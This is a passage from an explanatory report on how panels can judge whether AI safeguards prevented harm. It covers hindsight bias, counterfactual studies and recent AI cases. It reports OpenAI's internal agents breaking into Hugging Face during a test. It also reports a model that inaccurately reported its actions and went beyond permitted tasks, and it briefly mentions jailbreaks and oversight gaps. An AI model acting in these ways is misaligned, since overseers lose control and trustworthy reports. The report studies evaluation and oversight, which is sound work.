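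The wording of the question could also have affected the count. Evaluators gave the probability that conservation "prevented extinction", which the question explained as the probability that the species would have died out without it. These probabilities are equal only if conservation made survival certain. Suppose a species had a 60% chance of dying out without help and a 25% chance even with help. The formula gives a probability of prevention of (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 47%. The species would count toward the upper end of the range at 60% but not at 47%.

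Biologists can compare the panel's answer with estimates that rely less on judgments about single species. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reports 928 genuine changes in the official threat categories of land vertebrates between 1980 and 2008. Of these, 68 were improvements, and all but four of those resulted from conservation. Without those improvements, the overall decline would have been at least a fifth worse. *Inevitable fates?* compares what happened to birds and mammals that fell below 50 individuals in the wild, according to the conservation they had received. Conservationists did not choose species at random, according to the study, so the comparison shows an association and not the effect of their work. There is no similar record of hundreds of cases for AI safeguards.

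### Tracing claimed successes

When the people who run a safeguard say that it stopped particular attacks, a reviewer can ask what the safeguard contributed to each case.

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting the records of most Americans' phone calls. Officials defended the agency's surveillance programs with a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined these claims in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). It looked at what the phone records had added in each case and whether investigators already had the information or could have obtained it another way.

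The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to an investigation. One of the 12 cases was the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. Investigators found the main plotter by monitoring a foreign email address. The phone records then supplied a number for an accomplice, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice. The Board thought the program had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect in only one case, that of a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

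The agencies had strong reason to present their best cases, so the weakness of those cases is good evidence that the program had not exposed many plots. But the method covers only plots that somebody discovered. If some people gave up on an attack because they feared surveillance, there would be no investigation to trace. Two of the Board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the program. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that the program's value might become clear only during another large plot, when analysts needed to search the records quickly.

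Judging how much a trace helped also means asking whether investigators would have found the suspect without it. Once they have his name, the other ways of finding him look easy because of hindsight bias. A reviewer can reduce this bias by relying on dated records. If the FBI had a file on the accomplice before the phone number arrived, the reviewer doesn't have to imagine how the FBI might have found him.

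In the AI example, the panel could trace a group that asked for access to the model and was refused. It would investigate whether the group planned an attack, whether it had tried other tools, and what it did after the refusal. If the file contains no such request, the panel has to return to estimating the risk.

### Language models with a training cutoff

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If the company planned to release its model in March, another language model with a February cutoff could serve as an outcome-blind judge. It would receive the same file as a human panel and give a probability for question A. Staff could run it hundreds of times, adding a sentence that states the outcome in half of the runs to see how much this changes its answers. The effect on people may be different.

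Some systems now forecast well enough to make this worth considering. Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater tested their own system on questions about politics, economics and other subjects. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 498 questions, the system scored 0.1076 and a group of superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) scored 0.1110, a difference too small to be meaningful. On harder questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the 0.1106 scored by the market's prices.

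These scores concern only actual outcomes, so they don't show that a model can judge what would have happened otherwise. Alur and colleagues also found two weaknesses that affect any use of a model as a judge. Separate runs on the same question can give quite different answers, so the researchers combined many runs. Models also tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when the real probability is 85%. The researchers correct this with a formula that moves probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Without a similar correction, a model might greatly overstate a small risk, such as the 5% chance of an attack under the restriction.

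Knowledge of the outcome can also leak in through web searches. Alur and colleagues' system searches the web for news, and they told the search services to exclude articles published after the forecast date. Some later information still got through, partly because it is hard to establish when a web page was published or last updated. For example, a search for an analysis of Google's share price can return an article that reveals what the price later did. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such information.

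To find the leaks, they had another language model check the search results, then checked 502 of its decisions by hand. The model had flagged 81 results, of which 16 contained leaks and 65 were harmless. Of the 421 it had passed, 9 contained leaks. The researchers emphasize that the results it passes are mostly clean, and only about 2% of those in the sample contained leaks, but it missed 9 of the 25 leaks, more than a third. For a panel, one leaked article about the quiet year could affect every answer that follows. A model judging the company's decision should therefore work only from the file, without a web search.

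Even without search, a model may know the outcome. Alur and colleagues note that a single cutoff date simplifies what a model has learned, so a model with a February cutoff may still have learned about some later events. Staff could test for this by asking it about unrelated news from March and April. The wording of the prompt can also give away the outcome. Asking whether the restriction was "really necessary" reveals that there was a restriction and suggests that nothing happened. For older events such as Y2K, the method fails altogether, because every current model has learned from accounts by people who knew how they ended.

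The government would also need access to a model with the right cutoff when the panel meets, perhaps years after the decision. Companies withdraw old models, so somebody would have to save a working copy at the time. As with advance forecasts, this has to happen before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute.

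## How accurate counterfactual judgments are when they can be checked

People and language models can misjudge what would have happened even if they never learn how the year ended. In the AI example, nobody would ever find out. In a few other settings, researchers know the answer, at least on average, because they handed out a grant, a tool or a training course at random, or can rerun a simulated world with one thing changed.

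### What participants in experiments believe

When a lottery decides who gets help, the losers' outcomes show how the winners would have done without it, on average. Researchers can ask people in each group how they would have done in the other group and compare the answers with that group's actual outcomes.

McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals*, checked counterfactual judgments using a business plan competition in Nigeria whose winners received an average of $50,000. He asked participants how likely they would be to be running a firm if their result had been reversed, and how many employees and how much in monthly sales they would have. The grant had a large effect, which people who had not won estimated reasonably accurately. The winners were much less accurate. They greatly overestimated their chances of being in business without the money, and so underestimated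 the grant's effect.

The winners may have had the harder question. Someone without the money has to imagine receiving a large sum, and it is fairly easy to picture a firm that follows from it. A winner has to imagine never having had the money when her firm already exists and has customers, and its survival may look like the result of her own work. A panel reviewing a safeguard after a quiet year is in the winner's position, because the safeguard was there and things went well. Panelists who make the winners' mistake will think the year would have been quiet without the safeguard.

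In a trial among young people in Africa, Jakiela and her coauthors found that participants had "remarkably accurate" beliefs about how cash grants and training affected their choice of occupation. It may have helped that participants could easily tell whether they and their neighbors ran a business.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators*, used data from a randomized evaluation of the Job Training Partnership Act, a US law that paid for training for disadvantaged workers. They found that participants' survey answers about how the program had performed were unrelated to its impact as estimated from the experiment.

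The answers did correlate with how much service people had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much they had improved. A before-and-after comparison misleads when, for example, a woman enters a program just after losing her job, with no earnings, and earns $2,000 a month a year later. Similar people whom the lottery turned away earn $1,900 a month by then, because most people who lose a job find another. The program accounts for only $100 of the $2,000 increase she experienced.

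Panelists could rely on similar substitutes for the counterfactual. They can see how strict the restriction was, how quiet the year was, and whether there were fewer attacks than the year before. Each could influence their verdict without showing what would have happened under free release.

*Are Participants Good Evaluators*, a later book by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, applies the same test to two more programs, the National Supported Work Demonstration and Connecticut's Jobs First. According to its publisher, managers of training programs often rely on such surveys because they cannot afford a proper evaluation. The publisher calls the book the first attempt to assess these measures, although they were already in wide use.

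### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A clear example of a mistaken counterfactual judgment comes from a study by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose 246 tasks from their own projects, most of which would take an hour or two. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools.

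Before they started, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had shortened them by 20%. According to METR (2026), the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers' later estimate was therefore off by about 40 percentage points, and would still be off by 22 points if the true slowdown was only 2%.

The developers were wrong about how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. This was a counterfactual error, not hindsight bias, because they did not know the trial's result and their opinion hardly changed between forecast and recollection. They also had advantages that no panel on AI misuse will have. They did the work themselves, in projects they knew well, and they had done many comparable tasks without AI during the same months.

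METR's follow-up shows that such a check is hard to repeat. It started in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

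The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. So the 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of 2026. The gap between developers' beliefs and the measured times is still good evidence about people's judgment.

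Safeguards could become hard to test for the same reason. Once companies believe a restriction works, few will agree to choose at random which models go without it.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked the same counterfactual question in several ways. It asked how long last month's work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value would have been left without AI. METR worded the first and third questions so that the answers should roughly match, but they differed noticeably. Median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, and the median answer for speed was 3 times.

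METR gives reasons to doubt the higher figures. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could look at public results of the work for two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected.

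A panel can use this method even though nobody can check its answers. The chair can ask each panelist both "How likely is it that the restriction made the difference?" and "In how many of 100 such years would free release have led to an attack?" If a panelist's probability of prevention changes a great deal between the two questions, the report should show both answers. The formula given earlier connects the questions, so the panel can also use it to check whether the answers contradict each other.

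### Whether reviewers agree about preventable deaths

In most fields nobody has run a trial, so the only available check is whether reviewers agree. If two reviewers give incompatible answers about the same case, at least one is wrong, but reviewers who agree may both be wrong.

Doctors have studied this with patients who died in hospital. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 physicians review the records of 111 patients who had died at seven US hospitals for veterans. The share of deaths that counted as preventable depended heavily on the question:

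| What the reviewers had to judge | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Better care could at least possibly have prevented the death | 22.7% |
| Better care would probably or definitely have prevented it | 6.0% |
| With the best care, the patient would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health | 0.5% |

That is about 45, 12 and 1 of every 200 deaths. Part of the drop from 12 to 1 comes from a statistical adjustment, made because the reviewers varied a lot and a few very high ratings had pulled up the average. The rest comes from considering how long the patients would have lived with better care. Many were so ill that better care on the day they died would have gained them little time.

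The same question arises for the AI company's restriction. Suppose it stopped a group of attackers in May, but they would have had an equally good tool from elsewhere by the following February. The restriction then prevented an attack within the year but only postponed the harm. A panel needs to agree on how long harm must be delayed to count as prevented, as well as on what counts as a major attack.

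A critic in APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, suspected that some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that things were not as bad as people said. But the critic pointed out that the study's 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in the Medical Practice Study, the earlier research whose figures started the argument.

Two studies can produce similar averages even if their reviewers disagree about which patients could have been saved. Researchers measure this disagreement with a reliability score, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. The score ranges from 0, when ratings have nothing in common, to 1, when reviewers always agree. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* found a reliability of 0.27 for British reviewers and 0.22 to 0.23 for American ones, and notes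 that almost all earlier studies found values between 0.2 and 0.3. Reliability was practically the same whether reviewers chose from five categories or gave a percentage.

In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, members of a hospital committee reviewed the records of deceased patients a second time. They agreed well on whether medical care had harmed a patient, but only fairly well on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. Panelists who agree on everything that happened during the year should still expect to disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

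Adding reviewers helps. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.25, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.50 for the average of three reviewers and 0.75 for the average of nine. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each death, and 80% of the 1,920 ratings were zero. The study reports a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four. The formula predicts only 0.39 for four reviewers if one reviewer's reliability is 0.14, so one of the two reported figures may be a misprint, or the researchers may have calculated them in different ways.

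### Worlds that researchers can rerun

In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that people often make counterfactual claims without noticing. After the Soviet Union collapsed, conservatives said that Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said that the Soviet economy would have failed anyway. Both claims depend on what would have happened under a different American president, which no one can observe.

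Researchers can rerun a simulation, however. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, based its FOCUS program on this idea. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had examined whether counterfactual forecasts, or the lessons that organizations draw from them, are accurate. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. Barbara Mellers, who competed in the program with Tetlock, said in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that they tested counterfactual forecasts by comparing them with simulated games.

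Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a conference poster, describe how one of the competing groups worked. It put participants into teams of three and trained each on one of five simulations, among them the board game Stratego and a model of street traffic. Over six days, each team spent 12 hours on 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. The procedure had three steps:

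1. Participants studied the background, including what had really happened in the simulation, and looked for comparable cases.
2. Each participant drew up a causal model with at least five factors, noting the direction and size of each factor's influence, and then gave a first forecast.
3. The team discussed its disagreements, and each member revised their forecast.

The researchers then compared ways of combining the answers. Counting each member's first forecast along with the later one worked best, lowering the error score by 0.0066 compared with a plain average. Giving more weight to members who had followed the procedure closely lowered it by 0.0052. Weighting by members' confidence in themselves made almost no difference (0.0009). Giving more weight to members whose teammates trusted them raised the error by 0.0034, and giving more weight to those who had been more accurate about the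 factual outcome raised it by 0.0019.

The poster reports neither the error of the plain average nor any margin of uncertainty, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and all of them may be small. Still, they are among the few measurements of this kind. They give some support for counting panelists' first written answers in the final result, and a reason for caution about letting the most respected member decide, or the one who knows best what happened.

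There is little other evidence from the program. IARPA writes that FOCUS helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but gives no figures. *The “What If” Continuum*, Charles River Analytics' announcement of a competing method worth $4.5 million, describes a way of getting analysts to consider several paths events could have taken, but does not report how well it worked.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a newer test that uses language models and games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations compete. Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen between turns 90 and 270, such as how many cities a civilization will have. The researchers then continue the game and score the forecasts.

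Researchers can also copy a saved game, change one thing and play on. In two pilots, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Nine models forecast the results with and without being told about the change, and on average every model forecast the changed game more accurately when it was told. The gains were 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is modest evidence that models can reason about interventions.

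A control with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to interpret. Its Brier score was 0.169 when the question had no condition, 0.165 with a meaningless condition, and 0.360 with the real change to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 the model would get by always answering 50%. The changed games may have been harder to predict, which would explain how a forecast can be better than the uninformed one and still be poor.

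The models were not very good at ordinary forecasts of the game either. Their scores over all turns ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the average rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270. All nine could read the report almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in forecasting. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, since the more capable models tended to score better. In a pilot with ten people, the group's average forecast for quantities such as the number of cities had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all the answers.

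Neither test matches the panel's task exactly. FOCUS comes closer, because its participants knew what had happened in the original run. Forecasters in ForecastBench-Sim know only the situation at turn 60, so they make conditional forecasts, and no known outcome can bias them. An experimenter could easily show half of them how the original game ended before asking about the changed one. That would measure hindsight bias against a known truth, which none of Fischhoff's experiments could do.

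Lee and colleagues also propose replaying the same starting position many times with different random numbers and comparing each forecast with how often the event happens. If the event happened in 200 of 1,000 replays, the correct forecast would be 20%.

### How wide a panel's range should be

Tetlock says that when the experts on world politics he studied were 85% confident, they were right about 65% to 70% of the time. Their confidence implied odds of 5.7 to 1, but their accuracy corresponded to odds between 1.9 to 1 and 2.3 to 1, so they overstated the odds by a factor of about 2.4 to 3.

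Suppose that the odds behind each of the two risks in the AI example could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. This is a rough assumption, because Tetlock's experts forecast real events, but the checks described above give no reason to think that counterfactual judgments are more accurate. The probability of prevention then varies as follows:

| Error in the panel's figures | Risk without the restriction | Risk with it | Probability of prevention |
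|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 15.8% |
| Both risks are really lower | 9.1% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Both risks are really higher | 38.5% | 11.6% | 30.4% |
| Only the risk without the restriction is really higher, and the other is lower | 38.5% | 2.1% | 37.2% |
| The reverse | 9.1% | 11.6% | 0% |

In the last row, the restriction made an attack more likely, so the formula would give a negative number, and 0% means there is nothing to credit. The panel would have to report a range from 0% to 37% rather than the precise-looking 15.8%. Because every value in that range is below one half, the panel could say with some confidence that the restriction probably did not prevent an attack that year, but it could not say whether the chance that it did was one in twenty or one in three.

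The spread of panelists' answers reflects only the errors that differ from one person to the next. If ten experts all say between 12% and 20%, the true value can still lie outside that range, because they may share an error. METR's developers were on average wrong in the same direction, and asking more of them would have given a more precise estimate that was still wrong. The same problem applies to the people who judged whether conservation had saved a species, because they had the same information and knew which species had survived. A panel's range should be at least as wide as the disagreement among its members, and usually wider.

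There is no fixed correction for the middle of the range, because the Nigerian winners gave their grant too little credit and the developers gave AI too much. A panel cannot tell from these studies which mistake it is making.

### Whether the checks carry over to rare catastrophes

All of these studies looked at outcomes common enough to count, because many people run businesses and a developer finishes several tasks a week. A major attack on a power grid may happen only once in decades, which makes the panel's task harder in at least three ways.

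As with hindsight bias about rare harms, an error of one or two percentage points can change the verdict, though no one would notice it in a study of business owners. Checking small probabilities also takes many cases. If a panel puts a risk at 1% and the true risk is 2%, researchers would need about a thousand comparable cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simulator can generate that many in an afternoon, but fewer than a thousand AI models have been restricted.

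The third difficulty is that the opponents in Freeciv follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting them may not carry over to human adversaries who adapt. Real attackers who can't get one model may look for another or change their target, and a simulation will include this only if somebody thought to program it.

In the Freeciv simulation, the forecasting models gave a low value for each quantity, which the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. For the money in a civilization's treasury, about half of the outcomes were below that value by turns 240 to 270. The models had not allowed enough for wars and collapses far in the future. If panels make the same mistake when they judge rare disasters, the upper end of their range for the risk without a safeguard will be too low, especially when the question covers several years instead of one. But wars are routine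 in Freeciv, and experts who spend their careers thinking about catastrophes may err in the other direction.

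## Panels on AI warnings and safeguards

Nobody seems to have measured hindsight bias or outcome bias in judgments about AI safety. The closest work is *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find passages in news stories that may trigger cognitive biases in readers. Its entry on hindsight bias lists typical signs, such as claiming that people "should have known" or picking out early warnings while omitting how uncertain things were at the time. The list could help people prepare a panel's file, but it doesn't show how much experts change their probabilities once they know an outcome. Predictions about AI panels are therefore inferred from experiments with students, doctors and mock jurors, and from surveys about terrorism and Y2K.

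Those studies suggest that a panel will tend to underestimate a risk when no harm has occurred for a while, and that once harm has occurred, it will tend to overestimate what people could have foreseen. Recent AI cases include both types, and one in which the company never took the risky action, so there is no outcome to learn from.

### Warnings followed by quiet

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, and published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some researchers had called the warning a publicity stunt, and this criticism became easier to believe once the public was using far more capable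 models every day. Defenders of the staged release replied that it gave others time to study the model, and that a company should practice caution before a model is dangerous.

A panel would have two unusually good pieces of evidence on GPT-2. The first is that two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model in August 2019. The restriction therefore can't have kept a determined spammer from an equivalent for more than about six months, which makes it less likely that it prevented misuse. The second is the lack of noticeable misuse in the months after the full model became public in November. This is fairly strong evidence that the threat was small, although automated spam is hard to recognize and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The critics have a fair case that the danger was small, but not that OpenAI could have known this in February.

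The warnings about deepfakes in the 2024 elections are harder to judge, because people warned of different things. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI and the many elections ahead. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The US telecommunications regulator then declared that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls covered AI voices, and twenty technology companies signed an accord in Munich to combat deceptive AI content about elections. In December, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the year's major elections.

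Some observers conclude that the warnings about election deepfakes were exaggerated, and others that the rules, the accord and the companies' filters worked. Still others think the harm was real but took a form that fact-checkers don't count, such as politicians dismissing genuine recordings as fakes. The warning that deepfakes would circulate came true, but nobody has shown that one decided a national election that year. Unless a panel decides beforehand which warning it is judging, it can pick whichever one fits its verdict.

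OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the election. The refusals show that the filter worked as OpenAI intended, but many of those users probably wanted a joke, and anyone who wanted to deceive voters could use another image generator. To estimate what the filter prevented, a panel would need to know how many of the refused users had a harmful purpose and gave up.

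Claude Mythos Preview closely resembles the hypothetical model discussed so far. In April 2026 its developer, Anthropic, said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software first. If a panel allows one year, as in the AI example, the period ends in April 2027, and any verdict before then is provisional.

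If no major attack has come by then, skeptics can say that Anthropic exaggerated the danger and that the exaggeration brought it publicity and favored customers, while supporters can say that the head start let defenders make repairs. Hindsight bias will favor the skeptics. A panel could test the supporters' claim with a dated list of the flaws the selected organizations found and repaired. The panel would have to judge which of these flaws attackers would have found with the model, and how soon another company offered something comparable.

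### A breach and its reviewers

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. There had been general warnings of this kind of event. Apollo Research, a safety organization, notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that several groups had argued that testing shortly before public release is not enough, since serious risks can arise while a company is still using a model internally. Despite these warnings, outside testers often saw only the finished model.

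The verdicts since then differ in severity. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside researchers who had reviewed the breach, said afterwards that there was a lack of good approaches for overseeing many AI systems working together. This could support a milder verdict, that OpenAI failed at something nobody yet knew how to do, though a company without good methods of oversight could also have run a smaller test.

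When reviewers know about a breach, both biases should push them towards blame. They will find the old warnings, which will look more specific than they did at the time. If OpenAI knew about many of the 80 incidents before July, they are good evidence of what it could have foreseen. If it found most of them when it searched its records after the breach, they show how common the problem was, but not that anyone had noticed it. The panel therefore needs the date on which somebody at OpenAI first recognized each incident.

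The outside researchers had little time to establish such things. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent a total of six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers, and Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Hindsight may also have affected the analysis. Asking an AI agent to search thousands of messages for the causes of a breach reveals the outcome, and the agent may return the messages that fit it.

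Suppose informed people would have put the chance of such a breach at 20% before the test. Fischhoff's average odds multiplier of 1.96 would raise this to about 33% for reviewers who know it happened. That figure overstates what OpenAI could have foreseen. But it may be too low for a similar test in the future, because harm is strong evidence that the danger is real. In the simple model of the AI example, a single attack raised the figure to 40%. After a breach, a panel should often revise its view of the risk considerably without changing its view of the earlier decision. This is harder than after a quiet year, when both figures should hardly change.

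Apollo's post makes its own counterfactual claim that tests of the final version "could not have caught" the breach. This is almost true by definition, since the breach happened well before a final version existed. But it does not show that outside researchers working inside OpenAI would have caught the breach, which is the claim that matters for Apollo's proposal. They would have needed to look at the right test at the right time and persuade the company to stop it. Apollo published the post on September 29, 2026, and announced seven weeks later that OpenAI had given it such a role.

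*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) proposes reviewing AI incidents by imagining how they could have gone worse, a method that risk analysts have suggested for earthquakes and terrorist attacks. This is a sensible way to plan for the next breach, but it spells out only the bad outcomes. A panel that uses it to judge a past breach should therefore spend as much time on how somebody could have stopped the agents earlier.

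### A release that never happened

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends reports that the model also wrote better and handled complex jobs on its own.

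The article favors waiting for an honest AI. A business that wanted the better model could reply that the previous one also has faults and remains available, and that users could have checked the new one's work. Nobody can settle this by looking at what happened, because OpenAI never released the model to the public. There is therefore no result to cause hindsight bias or outcome bias in the usual sense.

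People will probably judge a model by what happened in other cases. The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's decision in September to halt training on its most powerful models may make any OpenAI release seem reckless. Later the effect may reverse, because OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. If one of those behaves well, some people will conclude that Astra would have been fine too. But OpenAI is investigating what caused the problems, so the later model may behave well only because OpenAI removed them. People made the same mistake when they decided, after a quiet New Year in 2000, that Y2K had never been a danger.

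The missing result also makes this an unusually good case for asking experts for their opinion now, because they would know about the breach but not how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in public. An outside expert who saw the test results could still estimate how likely serious harm would have been within a year of an October release.

### Who judges, and what they have at stake

Much of the judging now falls to embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can make METR remove information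 in a few predefined categories, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Lower-tier evaluators, such as the biosecurity organization SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety problems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

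Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, who says that none of the four has access to Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message each other. This may be the most damaging gap for a later panel, since old messages are better evidence of what people thought before an event than interviews are. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

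Embedded evaluators have a great advantage over a panel that meets a year later, because they are present before anyone knows the outcome. On the day the company decides on a release, they could write down its risk with and without a given safeguard. Someone else should compare those forecasts with the outcome, since the evaluators have a reason to view their own forecasts favorably.

Evaluators may have a conflict of interest when they depend on AI companies for money or for access to models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, asks in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) whether an auditor will stop getting work after an unfavorable report. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR took no payment from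 OpenAI for reviewing the breach, but it needs access to the companies' models, which a company can grant or withhold.

Panel members may also have an interest in the verdict itself. A company that restricted a model would like the panel to find that the restriction prevented an attack, and so would an evaluator who recommended it. After a year without an attack, these interests raise the estimated probability of prevention, while hindsight bias lowers it. After harm, the company would prefer a finding that nobody could have foreseen it, while people who had asked for more outside testing would prefer a finding that such testing would have caught the problem. These interests do not prove dishonesty, but a panel should record what each member recommended before the event, just as it records their forecasts.

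In September 2026, California's governor signed one bill creating a framework for independent organizations that check AI companies and another creating a public register of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps, and that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains a comparable provision. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that the government license independent organizations to test whether a company meets set safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warns that without government oversight these organizations could come to depend on the AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping".

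An auditor who applies fixed criteria is answering something close to question B, whether the company acted well, and does not need to know how things turned out. But the auditor may already know from the news. Anesthesiologists judged care more harshly when the injury was permanent, which suggests that auditors could grade identical safeguards differently if they examined one company just after a breach and another after a calm year. Criteria that the government fixes before the period begins should reduce this bias, especially if auditors have to check facts, such as whether someone reviews an agent's requests for internet access, rather than judge whether precautions were "adequate".

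Incident investigators always know the outcome, because it is the reason they are investigating. In July 2026, METR published a post about the questions that outside investigations of such incidents should answer and the access they might require. Lawyers for a state suing OpenAI also know the outcome, and they openly represent one side, so a panel should treat their account of what OpenAI should have known as an argument for that side.

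### A forecast already on record

A later panel could avoid relying on any of these people's memories if somebody had recorded forecasts in advance. For one AI risk, somebody has. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. They asked for the probability that one would happen in 2028 and how it would change under various conditions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the study, and these are the median experts' answers:

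| Condition | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include measures against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In one part of its summary, the institute adds that companies would also have to keep the models' files private. A panel can't tell from the 0.4% what one company's filter achieved without the checks on orders, because the figure covers the whole package of measures.

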